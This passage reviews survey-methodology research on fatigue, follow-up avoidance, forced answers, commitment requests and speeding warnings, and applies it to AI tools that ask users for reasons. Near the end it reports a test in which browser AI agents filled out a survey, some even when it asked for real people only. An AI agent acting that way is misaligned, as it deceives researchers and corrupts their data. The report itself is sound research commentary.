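Some questions asked people to list things without reminders, such as the gifts and loans they had given in the past month. On four of the five subjects covered this way, an extra hour of interviewing reduced the number of items people listed by 26% to 64%. Other questions went through a fixed list, such as one of about 35 foods. An extra hour made people 10% to 19% less likely to report an item on four of these nine lists, and made no clear difference on the other five. A fixed list may help tired people remember, but Jeong and colleagues point out that the two kinds of question covered different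 subjects, so comparing them isn't a fair test of the formats.

Reported food spending fell by 25% for each extra hour of survey before the spending questions. The random order moved those questions by only about 25 minutes, so the difference between the earliest and latest versions was closer to 10%.

The decline was mostly linear, with no sudden collapse near the end. But the shuffled blocks began well over an hour into the interview, so the experiment couldn't show what happened before then.

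Telephone interviews suggest that the decline starts much sooner. Jeong and colleagues also called some of the same people for 30 to 40 minutes at a time, with the spending questions at either the beginning or the end of the call. Asking those questions about 11 minutes later reduced the number of foods people reported by about 9%. At that rate, an hour would cut the number roughly in half, compared with a 12% cut per hour in person. Jeong and colleagues cite a similar result from a telephone survey in Ethiopia by Abay and colleagues, in which 15 more minutes of questions reduced the variety of foods people reported by 8% to 17%.

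Fatigue can also bias the results against whoever is described last. Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia (2021), in *Are we done yet?*, studied a survey in rural Ghana in which one person described the work of everyone in the household. They randomized the order of the household members and found that moving someone back one place reduced the number of activities reported for that person by 2.2%. The survey missed about one activity in twelve overall, but about one in nine for women and young people.

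An AI tool that goes through a document from top to bottom could have the same problem. A user may check suggestions for the introduction closely, then get tired and miss mistakes in the conclusion. Showing the sections in random order would spread the effects of tiredness across them, though it might make the document harder to follow.

### When longer surveys do no visible harm

Some experiments find that length has little or no effect on the quality of answers. Jeong and colleagues report that Laajaj and Macours shuffled the questions in a survey of farmers in western Kenya and found no effect of survey time. *Surely Shorter is Better?* describes an Austrian experiment with two versions of the European Social Survey, one lasting about 50 minutes and the other about 35. People completed the survey on their own, online or on paper. Response rates differed slightly between the versions, but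 who took part and how well they answered otherwise differed little. People who can choose when to fill in a questionnaire may be able to stop before they get tired, which is harder to do in an interview.

The polling company YouGov tested attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer that careless people tend to miss. People were about 7 percentage points more likely to pass late checks than early ones, although YouGov had expected them to do worse on the late ones.

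Dropout could produce a result like this. Suppose 1,000 people start a survey and 200 of them answer carelessly throughout. A check at the beginning catches all 200, so 80% pass. If half of the careless people quit before a check at the end, 800 of the remaining 900 pass it, or 89%. The pass rate rises by 9 points although nobody has become more careful.

Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same people from the first question to the last. Bowling, Gibson and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will the questions ever end?* and reported that individuals became more careless as they worked through a questionnaire. The designers of an AI tool should likewise compare each user's early and late reasons. Otherwise the average quality of the reasons might rise simply because the least patient users have stopped using the tool.

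### Tiredness and learning

Late answers can also change because people have learned how the survey works. If every "yes" leads to four more questions, they may start saying "no". This is called motivated misreporting, or follow-up avoidance. A break should help a tired person answer better, but people will still remember afterwards that "no" is quicker.

Eckman and Kreuter (2015), in *Misreporting to looping questions in surveys*, relate this to two burdens. One is the effort of answering a particular question, which people can reduce by thinking less. The other is the length of the whole survey, which they can reduce by giving answers that make it shorter. To shorten the survey, people have to notice which answers lead to more questions, so someone who avoids follow-ups is in one respect paying close attention.

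Jeong and colleagues tried to work out whether people reported less because they were tired or because they had learned to say "no" to avoid follow-up questions. The people they interviewed by phone had already answered much the same questions in at least seven earlier rounds. If learning were the only cause, they should have said "no" wherever the question came in the call. Instead they reported less when it came late, which suggests tiredness. But in the long interviews, people also reported fewer animals when the livestock questions came late. A tired person might forget buying onions but is less likely to forget owning a cow, so some people may have been avoiding follow-up questions on purpose. Jeong and colleagues think both explanations may be right. People could also know from the start that saying "no" avoids questions, but do it only once they are tired.

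### Asking the filter questions first

Researchers can test for follow-up avoidance more directly by hiding the connection between a "yes" and the questions that come after it. The answer to a filter question, such as "Have you ever held a part-time job?", determines whether a person gets follow-ups, in this case about dates, hours and industry. In the interleafed format, the follow-ups come immediately after each "yes", so people soon see the pattern. In the grouped format, people answer all the filter questions before they see any follow-ups, so when they learn that a "yes" leads to more questions, it's too late to change their answers.

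*Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) compares the two formats in four datasets. In each, researchers had randomly assigned people to a format.

| Survey | Filter questions | "Yes" answers, interleafed | "Yes" answers, grouped | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch web panel, April 2012 | 13 | 36.6% | 42.9% | 6.3 |
| Dutch web panel, May 2012 | 13 | 35.6% | 43.3% | 7.7 |
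| United States, in person, 2013 | 16 | 46.2% | 49.5% | 3.3 |
| Germany, by telephone, 2011 | 18 | 37.9% | 42.4% | 4.5 |

These gaps are between half a question and one question per person. The American gap is the least certain because only 304 people took part.

Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman (2015) argue in *Motivated misreporting* that interviewers also contribute to this kind of misreporting. An interviewer who knows that a "yes" will add several minutes also has a reason to want a "no". But the two largest gaps in the table come from a web panel with no interviewers, so respondents must be able to misreport without an interviewer's influence.

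In *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format*, Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011) found two further signs that people were avoiding follow-ups. The gap between the formats grew as people answered more filter questions, which would be expected if they were learning the pattern. It was also larger when the follow-ups were harder, so that a "no" saved more effort. Most of the questions weren't about sensitive subjects, so embarrassment is an unlikely reason for saying "no".

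Acquiescence could explain part of the gap, because the grouped format asks a long run of yes/no questions and people may fall into the habit of saying "yes". Suppose 40% of people in the interleafed format say they have had a part-time job, and 45% in the grouped format do. The true figure could be 45%, with some people in the interleafed format hiding jobs, or 40%, with some in the grouped format inventing them. Researchers need outside records to tell which, because the survey figures are the same in both cases.

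In *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) compared people's answers in the German telephone survey with administrative data. They found strong evidence that people underreported in the interleafed format, and less support for acquiescence. The grouped answers were more accurate. But people didn't always underreport, and in an earlier study, Kreuter and colleagues had checked some answers against records and found no sign that grouping improved accuracy. Avoidance explains the gap better than acquiescence does, but researchers can't assume it happens in every survey.

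In the study by Kreuter and colleagues, people left more of the follow-up questions unanswered when these were grouped at the end. Interviews for the US Census Bureau's *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions* also suggest that the grouped format may take more mental effort.

### Who avoids follow-ups

If people avoid follow-ups to save effort, those most reluctant to take part should do it most. Bach and colleagues estimated how likely each person had been to respond, using information such as age, employment history and earlier contacts with the survey. They compared the least likely quarter of respondents with the most likely quarter. The gap between the formats was not significantly larger among the reluctant respondents in any of the four datasets.

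This is fairly weak evidence against the theory's claim about motivation. In the first round of the Dutch panel, the gap was 5.5 points among the most willing people and 1.75 points larger among the reluctant ones. The margin of error on that difference was about 3 points either way, so the results don't rule out a gap among reluctant people nearly twice as large as the gap among the most willing.

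Experience with a survey also seems to do less harm than we might expect. *Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman's summary of more than a decade of research, describes a study of over 10,000 people who completed four rounds of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. They could have learned in the first round which answers brought more questions, but their answers didn't get worse and tended to improve. But months can pass between rounds, which gives people more time to forget how to avoid the extra questions than someone who uses an AI tool every day would have.

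### A reason only for saying no

An AI tool creates the same shortcut if it asks for a reason after only one of the user's choices. Suppose a tool recommends how much stock a chain of shops should order. The buyer can accept a recommendation with one click, but rejecting it requires typing a reason, which takes 30 seconds. Similarly, hospital software often requires doctors to give a reason for overriding a warning but not for following it.

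How much this matters depends on how much extra work a mistake causes the buyer. Suppose that every wrong decision, whether to accept or to reject, later adds five minutes of work, and that the buyer thinks there is a 52% chance that a recommendation is wrong. Accepting it adds an expected 0.52 × 300 = 156 seconds. Rejecting it adds 0.48 × 300 = 144 seconds, so without the box the buyer would reject. With the box, rejecting takes 144 + 30 = 174 seconds, so accepting is quicker.

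The two choices cost the same when the chance that the recommendation is wrong is

½ + (typing time ÷ (2 × cost of a mistake))

If typing takes 30 seconds and the buyer loses five minutes to a mistake, this is 0.5 + 30 ÷ 600, or 55%. It rises to 75% if the company bears most of the damage and the buyer loses only one minute. When the tool asks for a reason only after an acceptance, accepting takes the extra typing time, so we subtract the second term instead of adding it.

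| The tool requires a reason for | Buyer rejects above this chance of error (five-minute mistake) | Buyer rejects above this chance of error (one-minute mistake) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither choice | 50% | 50% |
| Rejecting only | 55% | 75% |
| Accepting only | 45% | 25% |
| Both choices | 50% | 50% |

In the worst case for the company, a buyer who is 70% sure that a recommendation is wrong will still accept it. Real buyers don't calculate this, but neither do survey respondents, who still learn to answer "no" to avoid follow-up questions. Beck and colleagues saw the same tendency when people had to correct the AI errors they flagged.

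Asking for a reason whether the buyer accepts or rejects a recommendation removes the difference only if both reasons take equally long to write, and they may not. "Looks fine" takes two seconds to type and is enough for almost any acceptance, while a buyer who rejects a recommendation may feel obliged to explain what is wrong with it.

The company could also borrow the grouped format and let the buyer decide on a batch of recommendations before any boxes appear. During the first batch, the buyer wouldn't know that rejecting a recommendation creates extra work, but they would know by the second. The buyer would also make each decision before having to think of a reason for it. If the company wants the boxes to make buyers reconsider, it would have to let them change their decisions afterward.

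## Experiments on open-ended questions that must be answered

The closest survey equivalent to a justification prompt that a buyer can't skip is a question that asks people to choose an answer and then explain their choice in their own words. Luebker's *How Much is a Box?* traces this idea to work by Schuman in 1966. Most surveys let people leave the explanation blank, and many do. According to Zuell, Menold and Koerber's *The Influence of the Answer Box Size on Item Nonresponse*, people skip open-ended questions much more often than closed ones because writing an answer takes more effort. Researchers who want complete data can turn on forced answering, which stops people from continuing until they have answered. An open-ended "why" question with this setting works much like a justification prompt.

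### Judging a written answer

In *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2009) judged students' answers by their length, the number of themes, whether the student elaborated on a theme, how long the answer took, and whether the student skipped the question. One student wrote that they had chosen Washington State University because of its people, and added that anyone on campus would return a shout of "Go Cougs!!" Coders coded the 45-word answer as one theme with elaboration, because everything after the first sentence was about the people.

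All of these measures can mislead. One student might reject an AI tool's suggested dataset with the words "Wrong years", while another accepts it and writes, "It is a good dataset, it is useful, and it will make my proposal better." The second reason has 15 words and arguably three themes, but only the first contains anything the student could have learned by looking at the dataset. A slow answer might come from careful checking or from an interruption such as a phone call. A person might leave a blank because they honestly have nothing to say. When answers are required, the number of blanks is always zero, so it can't be used as a measure.

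Coders don't always agree on the themes in an answer. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, two coders agreed on 79% of the answers they both read. Coders find it easier to agree on which answers are nonsense, but that doesn't help with an answer like "seems reasonable," which isn't nonsense. Smyth and colleagues don't claim to know whether the answers were valid, which they consider nearly impossible to establish for an open-ended question.

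### Forced and voluntary answers

In *Forced-response in online surveys*, Stieger, Reips and Voracek (2007) report an online study at the University of Vienna in which 64.1% of people quit when they had to answer every question, compared with 18.6% when they didn't. Men quit earlier than women. The researchers call the study a quasi-experiment, which usually means that assignment was not fully random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

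For *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys* (2015), Décieux, Mergener and colleagues emailed about 20,000 students at two German universities, and 625 took part in a survey of roughly 100 items about relationships and sex. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first could skip questions, the second saw an error page if they tried to skip, and the third had to answer but could choose "prefer not to answer".

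| | Free to skip | Forced | Forced, with "prefer not to answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 219 | 205 | 201 |
| Tried to skip a question | 36.1% | 39.0% | 16.9% |
| Quit the survey | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Admitted some dishonest answers | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |

Requiring an answer made almost no difference to how many people quit. Décieux and colleagues argue that this hides a real effect, because most people in the forced group never tried to skip, so they never found out that they couldn't. Among the 80 who did try, 35% quit, compared with 9% of people who had never seen the error page and had no "prefer not to answer" option.

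This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because people who try to skip questions are likely to be less willing to finish anyway. The percentages imply that about 29 people in the forced group quit, 28 of whom had tried to skip. But about 30 people quit in the slightly larger group that was free to skip. If the error page had driven many people away, more people in the forced group should have quit.

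The error page may still have affected when people quit. Among the 80 who saw it, dropouts jumped by 7.5 percentage points, or six people, at an open-ended question about what they would like to change in their partner.

The "prefer not to answer" option seems to have made people more honest. Being free to skip does not easily explain this by itself, because the first group could also skip but had not been told so. Perhaps people need to see that they can skip before they do. The measure of honesty is limited, since it relies on people to admit that they lied and leaves out those who quit before reaching the question.

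Sischka, Décieux and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior*, report a later experiment in which forced answering increased dropout and shortened open-ended answers. *The influence of Forced Answering on response behavior in Online Surveys* (2017), a poster by four of the same researchers, gives figures for 914 students at two German universities. At the start, the survey told a random group that they had to answer each question to reach the next page, and told the rest that they could skip any question. At any given point, people in the forced group were about 1.5 times as likely to quit, though the margin of error ranged from almost no difference to about twice as likely. Forcing raised the share of meaningless answers to the open-ended question from 0.8% to 3.6% and shortened the average answer from 74 characters to 54. It had no overall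 effect on how many people admitted to answering dishonestly.

The forced answers could be shorter on average even if nobody wrote less, because forcing adds short answers from people who would otherwise have left the box blank. Suppose 80 people out of 100 are willing to answer and write 74 characters on average, whether or not they have to. The other 20 leave the box blank if they can, and type ten characters if they can't. If the researchers average only the answers they receive, the average is 74 characters in a voluntary survey and about 61 in a forced one. This effect probably explains some of the real drop. A company that makes its reason box compulsory should likewise expect the average reason to get shorter, even if the staff who already wrote good reasons continue to do so.

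Décieux and colleagues also mention experiments with survey panels in which forced answering had no effect on dropout. Panel members earn points or other rewards for finishing. Employees who have to use an AI tool at work are more like these panel members than like students answering an unpaid survey about their romantic relationships. The employees can't easily stop using the tool because of a required text box, so any harm from forcing would appear mainly in their answers.

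### Resentment as a separate cause

People who write nonsense in a compulsory box may be saving effort, but they may also be annoyed. Reactance is psychologists' term for the urge to regain a freedom that someone has taken away. A survey respondent can regain it by quitting, lying or typing rubbish. Reactance can also lead to satisficing, because an annoyed person has less motivation to answer well.

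An easier question should help someone who is saving effort, but it won't do much for someone who objects to having to answer. That person might write a full reason if the box were optional. An exit button should also reduce resentment, but people who are just tired will press it too.

The experiment with 914 students measured resentment with four items, such as "The questionnaire made me angry", on a scale from 1 to 5. Forcing answers raised the average by only 0.1 points. In the poster's statistical model, this extra resentment raised the odds of quitting by about 13%, while forcing answers doubled the estimated odds overall. The estimate of the total effect is very uncertain, but resentment seems to account for only a small part of it. Students rated their resentment after they had finished or quit, so the model can't establish that the resentment came before quitting.

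Resentment could affect users' decisions as well as the reasons they give. Reactance theory holds that people find an option less attractive when someone pushes them toward it. Requiring a reason only for rejecting a suggestion gives users an incentive to accept more suggestions, but users who feel pushed toward accepting might reject more out of defiance. The forced-answering experiments didn't include such a decision, so they can't show which tendency is stronger.

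### Bigger boxes and better explanations

People write more when a survey's design or wording encourages longer answers. Smyth and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in web surveys of Washington State undergraduates, with between 1,054 and 1,528 students in each survey: an answer box twice the size, a note that answers could be longer than the box, and a statement that the question was very important to understanding the student experience. They analyzed early and late responders separately because late responders are probably less motivated.

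| Change | Early responders | Late responders |
|---|---|---|
| Box twice the size | No significant change | 3 to 7 more words |
| Note that answers can exceed the box | 6 to 18 more words | 10 to 19 more words |
| Sentence on importance (one question in 2006) | 9 more words | 14 more words |

The larger box helped only the late responders, which fits satisficing theory, since motivated people should need less encouragement. Some of the extra words added content. With the sentence on importance, late responders' answers to the 2006 question averaged 2.8 themes instead of 2.2, and the share who elaborated rose from 38% to 57%.

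The effects of these methods depend on how they are combined. On another question, the sentence on importance added 8 to 12 words when the box was small but had no significant effect on length when it was large. In the 2004 survey, a longer introduction that also asked students to take their time raised the share who skipped the question by 4 to 6 percentage points. Skipping didn't rise in 2006, when the same combination reduced it among early responders. Still, asking people to take care may put some of them off, and in a tool that doesn't let them skip, they might type a stock phrase instead.

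### Following up on vague answers

An interviewer who hears "it's reasonable" can ask what the person means, and web surveys can now do something similar. *Higher data quality in web probing with EvalAnswer* (Kaczmirek, Meitinger and Behr, 2017) describes a tool that recognizes several kinds of non-answer and suggests a follow-up question suited to each. Asking again can also be an alternative to forcing people to answer. Décieux and colleagues cite a study by de Leeuw and colleagues in which response rates were highest when people could skip a question but then got a polite request to answer it.

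In *Asking probing questions* (2012), Behr and colleagues got more meaningful answers to follow-up questions when they showed people the original question and their own reply to it. People became less likely to answer a follow-up as the number of earlier ones grew. Those who did answer wrote slightly more, probably because the least willing people had stopped answering and the more talkative ones remained. *Effects of the Number of Open-Ended Probing Questions on Response Quality* compared 13 follow-ups with 21, with 120 people in each group, and found no loss of quality in the longer version.

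In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) asked 2,243 Americans about tariffs and about letting undocumented immigrants stay legally. After choosing an answer, some people had to answer a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", while others talked with an AI interviewer told to ask at most three follow-ups. Some groups had no answer to choose first, and others talked to the AI before choosing.

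People who talked to the AI wrote more than twice as many words as those who answered the fixed question, and gave about 0.6 to 0.75 more reasons per issue. Some of this increase is to be expected, since they had more questions to answer. Surveys with the AI also took longer, but people were almost as satisfied with them.

This experiment also offers rare survey evidence on whether giving a reason changes the original answer. Later in the survey, Austin and colleagues asked about both issues again. These are the increases in the share of people who changed their answer, compared with people who had never had to explain it:

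| Issue | After the fixed "why" question | After the AI's follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 6 points | 13 points |
| Tariffs | 3 points (not clearly different from zero) | 8 points |

Having to explain an opinion led some people to reconsider it, and a conversation with an AI did so more than a single text box. But opinions on tariffs have no correct answer, so we can't say whether people changed their minds for the better. Their answers moved very slightly toward the extremes after the AI's follow-ups, which could mean that explaining a view made some people hold it more strongly. A user who explains why an AI suggestion is good might likewise become more convinced of it.

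Follow-ups can also irritate people. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) notes that chatbots often misunderstand answers to open-ended questions, which frustrates users. In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025) had 50 people play clients describing a design project. An AI assistant made their descriptions clearer, but people rated it less efficient and less dependable.

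### Answers written by AI

People who must answer an open-ended question can now ask a chatbot to write the answer instead of thinking of a reason or typing a thin one. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of about 800 study participants surveyed through the recruitment site Prolific had used language models to help them answer open-ended questions. Fewer than 10% did so very frequently, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024). The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, so these answers weren't necessarily careless. Many also said they used AI when instructions were unclear, which fits satisficing theory's claim that people are more likely to take shortcuts when a task is difficult.

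Zhang and colleagues also compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers they generated using language models. The AI answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and sometimes more hostile. If enough people submit AI text, researchers could miss real disagreement. However, real respondents may edit what the AI gives them, so their answers may differ from the ones generated for this comparison.

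Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for AI use in a real survey about drones and privacy, which 250 Americans took in the summer of 2025. They suspected people of using AI if they copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. In the standard version of the survey, they suspected 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older site where people do small online tasks for money. The 8% is compatible with the 34% that Zhang and colleagues found, because their figure is the share who had ever used AI in surveys, rather than in a single short one.

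The suspected AI answers were better by the usual measures. On a question about how drone operators should handle personal data, they had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the other answers. They were also more similar to one another in meaning, averaging 0.54 compared with 0.35 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

Of the suspected AI users, 67% passed a multiple-choice check on whether they had understood the survey, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots could easily answer this question, so Xu and Malkin think people used AI for the text boxes and clicked through the rest. An AI tool that requires reasons could likewise get a polished reason with a careless decision. However, judging from the figures, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 people came from Prolific. The comparison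 is therefore largely between two websites, and Mechanical Turk had problems with careless answers long before chatbots.

When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of people still seemed to have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions. Some people had apparently disabled the code that blocked pasting. On Prolific, suspected use fell from four people out of 50 to none when people were asked to promise not to use AI, but a change this small could be due to chance. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, warns that such requests could give people the idea of using AI. Of the 100 respondents who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI-written ones, and others may have missed them.

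People can also have an AI agent that controls a web browser fill out the entire survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested agents on the standard survey with a simple instruction to fill it out. Perplexity's agent completed it in all ten attempts, Anthropic's Claude in five, and Google's Gemini in none. When the survey asked for answers from real people only, Claude completed it in none of 30 attempts and Perplexity in seven.

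In an AI tool, a word minimum could make students more tempted to have a chatbot write the reason. Elkhodr and Gide require 50 to 75 words for each decision, which would take a student several minutes to write but a chatbot only seconds. A lecturer could look for suspiciously similar reasons, but students who accept similar suggestions may have come up with similar reasons themselves.

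## Trials of ways to make respondents try harder

Blocking pasted text, as Xu and Malkin did, removes one shortcut, but people can still type "yes" and move on. Satisficing theory suggests addressing the causes by making the task easier or giving people more reason to do it well. Ability, the third factor in the theory, is hard to change in the middle of a questionnaire. In online surveys, however, software can also detect a careless answer as it happens and interrupt.

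In the narrative review *Preventing satisficing*, Blazek and Siegel (2023) note that researchers have often reviewed ways to detect satisficing but have paid less attention to preventing it. Their review describes trials without combining the results, and there doesn't seem to be a meta-analysis of ways to prevent satisficing. We therefore have to compare individual trials, which often measure different things.

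Many of the trials measure signs of effort, such as time spent or questions skipped, which can improve while the answers stay the same. Someone who gets a warning for rushing can wait five seconds and then click the option they would have clicked anyway. Trials are more informative if the questions have known answers or the researchers can check the answers against records.

### Making the task easier

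Better wording, such as the item-specific questions that Saris and colleagues tested, can improve answers even if nobody tries harder. Researchers can also ask about an experience while it is happening, so that people have less to remember. *The benefits of in situ reporting* compares surveys that public transit riders answered during a trip with surveys they answered afterwards. Riders sped through fewer surveys during trips (39.8%, compared with 47.3% afterwards) but straightlined more (38.8%, compared with 28.3%). After the researchers adjusted for how many surveys each rider had already completed, the straightlining difference disappeared and the speeding difference was no longer quite statistically significant. These results weakly support asking AI users for a reason at the moment they decide.

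Explanations can make a hard question easier, but often fewer than 10% of respondents use optional clarifications, according to *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a system that used skin sensors and mouse movements to guess when someone was struggling with a general knowledge question, such as how a turbocharger works, and then offered an explanation written by AI. In a trial with 32 people, well-timed help raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 62%.

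That is a large improvement, but an explanation of how a turbocharger works nearly gives away the answer. People may have scored higher without thinking harder, because the AI's explanation gave them the information they needed. An AI tool that explains its own suggestion could likewise help users decide correctly when the explanation is right and mislead them when it is wrong.

Shortening the task also reduces the burden. Xu and Malkin tested whether a shorter survey would make people less likely to have AI write their answers. They suspected that 8% of people who took the shorter version used AI, compared with 2% of those who took the longer one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They still think a very long survey with many compulsory open-ended questions would tempt even well-meaning people to use AI.

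### Giving people more reason to try

In the 1970s, the survey researcher Charles Cannell and colleagues began asking people to sign a promise before a face-to-face interview that they would answer carefully. This generally improved the answers. In an online survey, people have no interviewer to make the promise to, so it might mean less to them.

In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) tested an online version with 2,565 members of volunteer panels. Half, chosen at random, read that the researchers relied on them to be thoughtful, then chose whether to commit to reading each question carefully. They could take part either way. The other half saw a thank-you message. Everyone later answered seven arithmetic questions about health risks, such as converting 1 in 1,000 to a percentage.

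Almost everyone asked to commit (99%) did so. On average, people in this group answered 2.0 of the seven questions too fast to have read them properly, compared with 2.4 in the other group. The request also raised the share of college graduates who got at least six answers right from 26.8% to 38.8%, but made no significant difference for people with less education. The promise itself may not have caused these effects, because the other group's thank-you message didn't mention being thoughtful and required no click.

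Qualtrics, a survey software company, describes a trial with about 4,000 people in *Improve data quality by using a commitment request instead of attention checks* (2022). Among people who agreed to the commitment request, 4.6% failed at least two of 11 quality checks, compared with 11% of a control group. The checks included ones for straightlining (giving the same answer to a series of questions) and inconsistent answers.

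This comparison makes the request to commit look more effective than it was, because it leaves out 34 people who declined, 44% of whom failed at least two checks. Including them raises the 4.6% to about 6.7%, which is still clearly below 11%. But the results also omit 17% of the people assigned to the commitment group and 14% of the control group. If the extra 3 percentage points in the commitment group were all careless people who quit, most of the benefit would disappear.

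The evidence on open-ended questions is less encouraging. In *Can you commit to this survey?*, Katz, Virgile and colleagues (2021) tested a commitment request at the US Census Bureau with 158 people, who had to explain terms such as "private mortgage insurance" in their own words. All 75 people who saw the request agreed to it, but they didn't consistently write longer or better answers than the control group. When asked to explain mortgage insurance, 39% of them gave a substantive answer, compared with 58% of the control group.

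Respondents who committed were more likely to say they had consulted their records (26% compared with 13%), though this difference comes from only 20 people. They may have looked at their mortgage statements, but people who have just promised to be careful may also be more inclined to claim they did.

*Respondent commitment* describes a German employment survey that checked answers against administrative records. It reports promising effects, particularly when people who agreed to commit are compared with those who declined. That comparison isn't a fair test of the request, since people who decline are probably less careful to begin with. In *Commitment Requests Do Not Affect Truth-Telling in Laboratory and Online Experiments* (2023), asking people to sign a no-cheating declaration didn't make them more honest in a game where they could gain by lying. A promise may therefore do more to prevent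 carelessness than deliberate lying.

Researchers can also explain why the answers matter instead of asking for a promise. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, a sentence about a question's importance led students to write longer answers with more themes. Huang, Bilgen and Srivastava (2025), in *Targeting Panelists Who Are Chronically Providing Suboptimal Responses*, tried this on about 2,000 members of an American survey panel who often sped, straightlined or skipped questions. They emailed a random group of these members to explain why good data matters and how much the panel valued them. Over the next six months, these behaviors, taken together, were less common in the emailed group, and its members were no more likely to stop answering surveys. But the effect faded with time, and the trial measured only signs of effort.

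A blunter approach is to tell people that someone will check their answers. In *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, Clifford and Jerit (2015) randomly assigned 1,168 Americans to see one of four messages or none. They measured attention with two ordinary-looking questions that contained an instruction to choose a particular option instead of answering normally, so people who skimmed the instruction would fail.

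| Message at the start | Passed first check | Passed second check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 64% |
| Researchers will check the answers | 66% | 79% |
| The same, with a reminder of anonymity | 63% | 77% |
| Request to commit to careful answers | 46% | 76% |
| Promise to compare their opinions with the nation's | 39% | 69% |

The message about checking seems to have worked best, but it also revealed that the survey contained simple questions that tested whether people read the instructions. Some people may have watched for these questions without reading anything else more carefully. That can't fully explain the result, because people who saw this message also spent longer on the survey and skipped fewer questions.

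Clifford and Jerit also counted socially desirable answers, which make the respondent look good. None of the messages increased these overall, but the commitment request and the promise of feedback each led highly educated people to give about 0.4 more of them, out of a possible seven.

Voting records showed that at least some of these answers were false. Among graduates who hadn't voted in 2010, the promise of feedback raised the share who claimed to have voted by an estimated 31 percentage points. If anything, the messages seem to have made less educated people more accurate. As a result, the link between education and voter registration looked stronger than it was. The correlation was 0.15 in the official records and 0.12 in the answers of people who saw no message, but between 0.25 and 0.36 in the answers of those who saw one.

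A similar problem could arise if an AI tool tells staff that a manager will read their reasons. Some would check the AI's suggestions more carefully, but others would write that they had checked them without doing so, because that is what the manager wants to read.

Payment has done little to improve answers. It made no consistent difference in the experiments by Hill and Roberts or by Beck and colleagues. In a national telephone survey, paying people $5 in advance led them to skip fewer questions but barely changed order effects or open-ended answers.

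### Catching low effort as it happens

Conrad and colleagues also tested immediate warnings to people who answered too fast. They set the limit at 350 milliseconds per word, or three and a half seconds for a ten-word question, which is less time than most people need to read it. Anyone who answered faster saw a request to give the question enough thought and an offer to let them go back.

Across six experiments, between 37% and 85% of people who got no warning sped on at least one of seven questions. Among speeders, warnings reduced the average number of rushed questions by 0.2 to 0.6. The reduction was statistically significant in five experiments and just short of significance in the other.

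A single warning worked about as well as repeated warnings. Warnings were as effective late in the questionnaire as early on, and they worked again when the same people took a second survey a month later. Very few people quit because of them. In the first experiment, seven people quit after repeated warnings and none quit without them, but the next three experiments showed no clear increase in quitting.

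Slowing down didn't make people more accurate overall. In the arithmetic experiment, 22.6% of people in the warning group got at least six of the seven answers right, compared with 22.0% of people in the group without warnings. People who went back and changed an answer did no better than those who didn't.

Warnings did seem to help people with some college education but no bachelor's degree, raising the share with at least six right answers from 16.0% to 22.2%. This modest difference could well have arisen by chance, since there were three education groups to compare. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the questions were too hard for less educated people and easy enough for graduates to do well without a warning. But only 34.3% of unwarned graduates got at least six right, so they had plenty of room to improve, and the commitment request helped them.

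A warning about one shortcut may also discourage others. Conrad and colleagues found less straightlining after speeding warnings in one experiment (9.5% compared with 12.8%), but not in three others. Straightlining was lowest, at 6.2%, among people who had also been asked to commit. Zhang and Conrad (2018), in *Intervening to Reduce Satisficing Behaviors in Web Surveys*, warned people about either speeding or straightlining within grids. Either warning reduced both behaviors in later grids, and people wrote longer answers to an open-ended question.

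Researchers concluded that warnings can improve how people answer but can also encourage socially desirable answers. After a warning, people gave more of these answers about marijuana use and exercise, presumably because they felt watched.

Straightlining warnings might also prompt people to change identical ratings that were honest. *Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation* describes a pop-up that appears when someone gives every item in a grid, or all but one, the same rating. It tells them that they "seem to have given very similar ratings" and asks whether they want to reconsider.

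Skipped questions are easier to detect than low-effort answers. *The effects of interactive requests on the quantity and quality* reports an experiment with about 3,100 people in ten countries, in which a follow-up request appeared after a skipped question. The request reduced skipping by up to 47%, depending on the question and the survey's design, without making the answers worse.

Attention checks like those in Clifford and Jerit's experiment are mainly a way to identify careless people. Oppenheimer and colleagues introduced this type in 2009 as the "instructional manipulation check". A single check is unreliable. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) illustrates this with data from a study by Berinsky and colleagues that used four checks. 81% of people passed a check about their favorite color and 81% passed one about their feelings, but the correlation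 between the two was only 0.44. From these figures, we can calculate that about 45% of the people who failed one of these checks passed the other.

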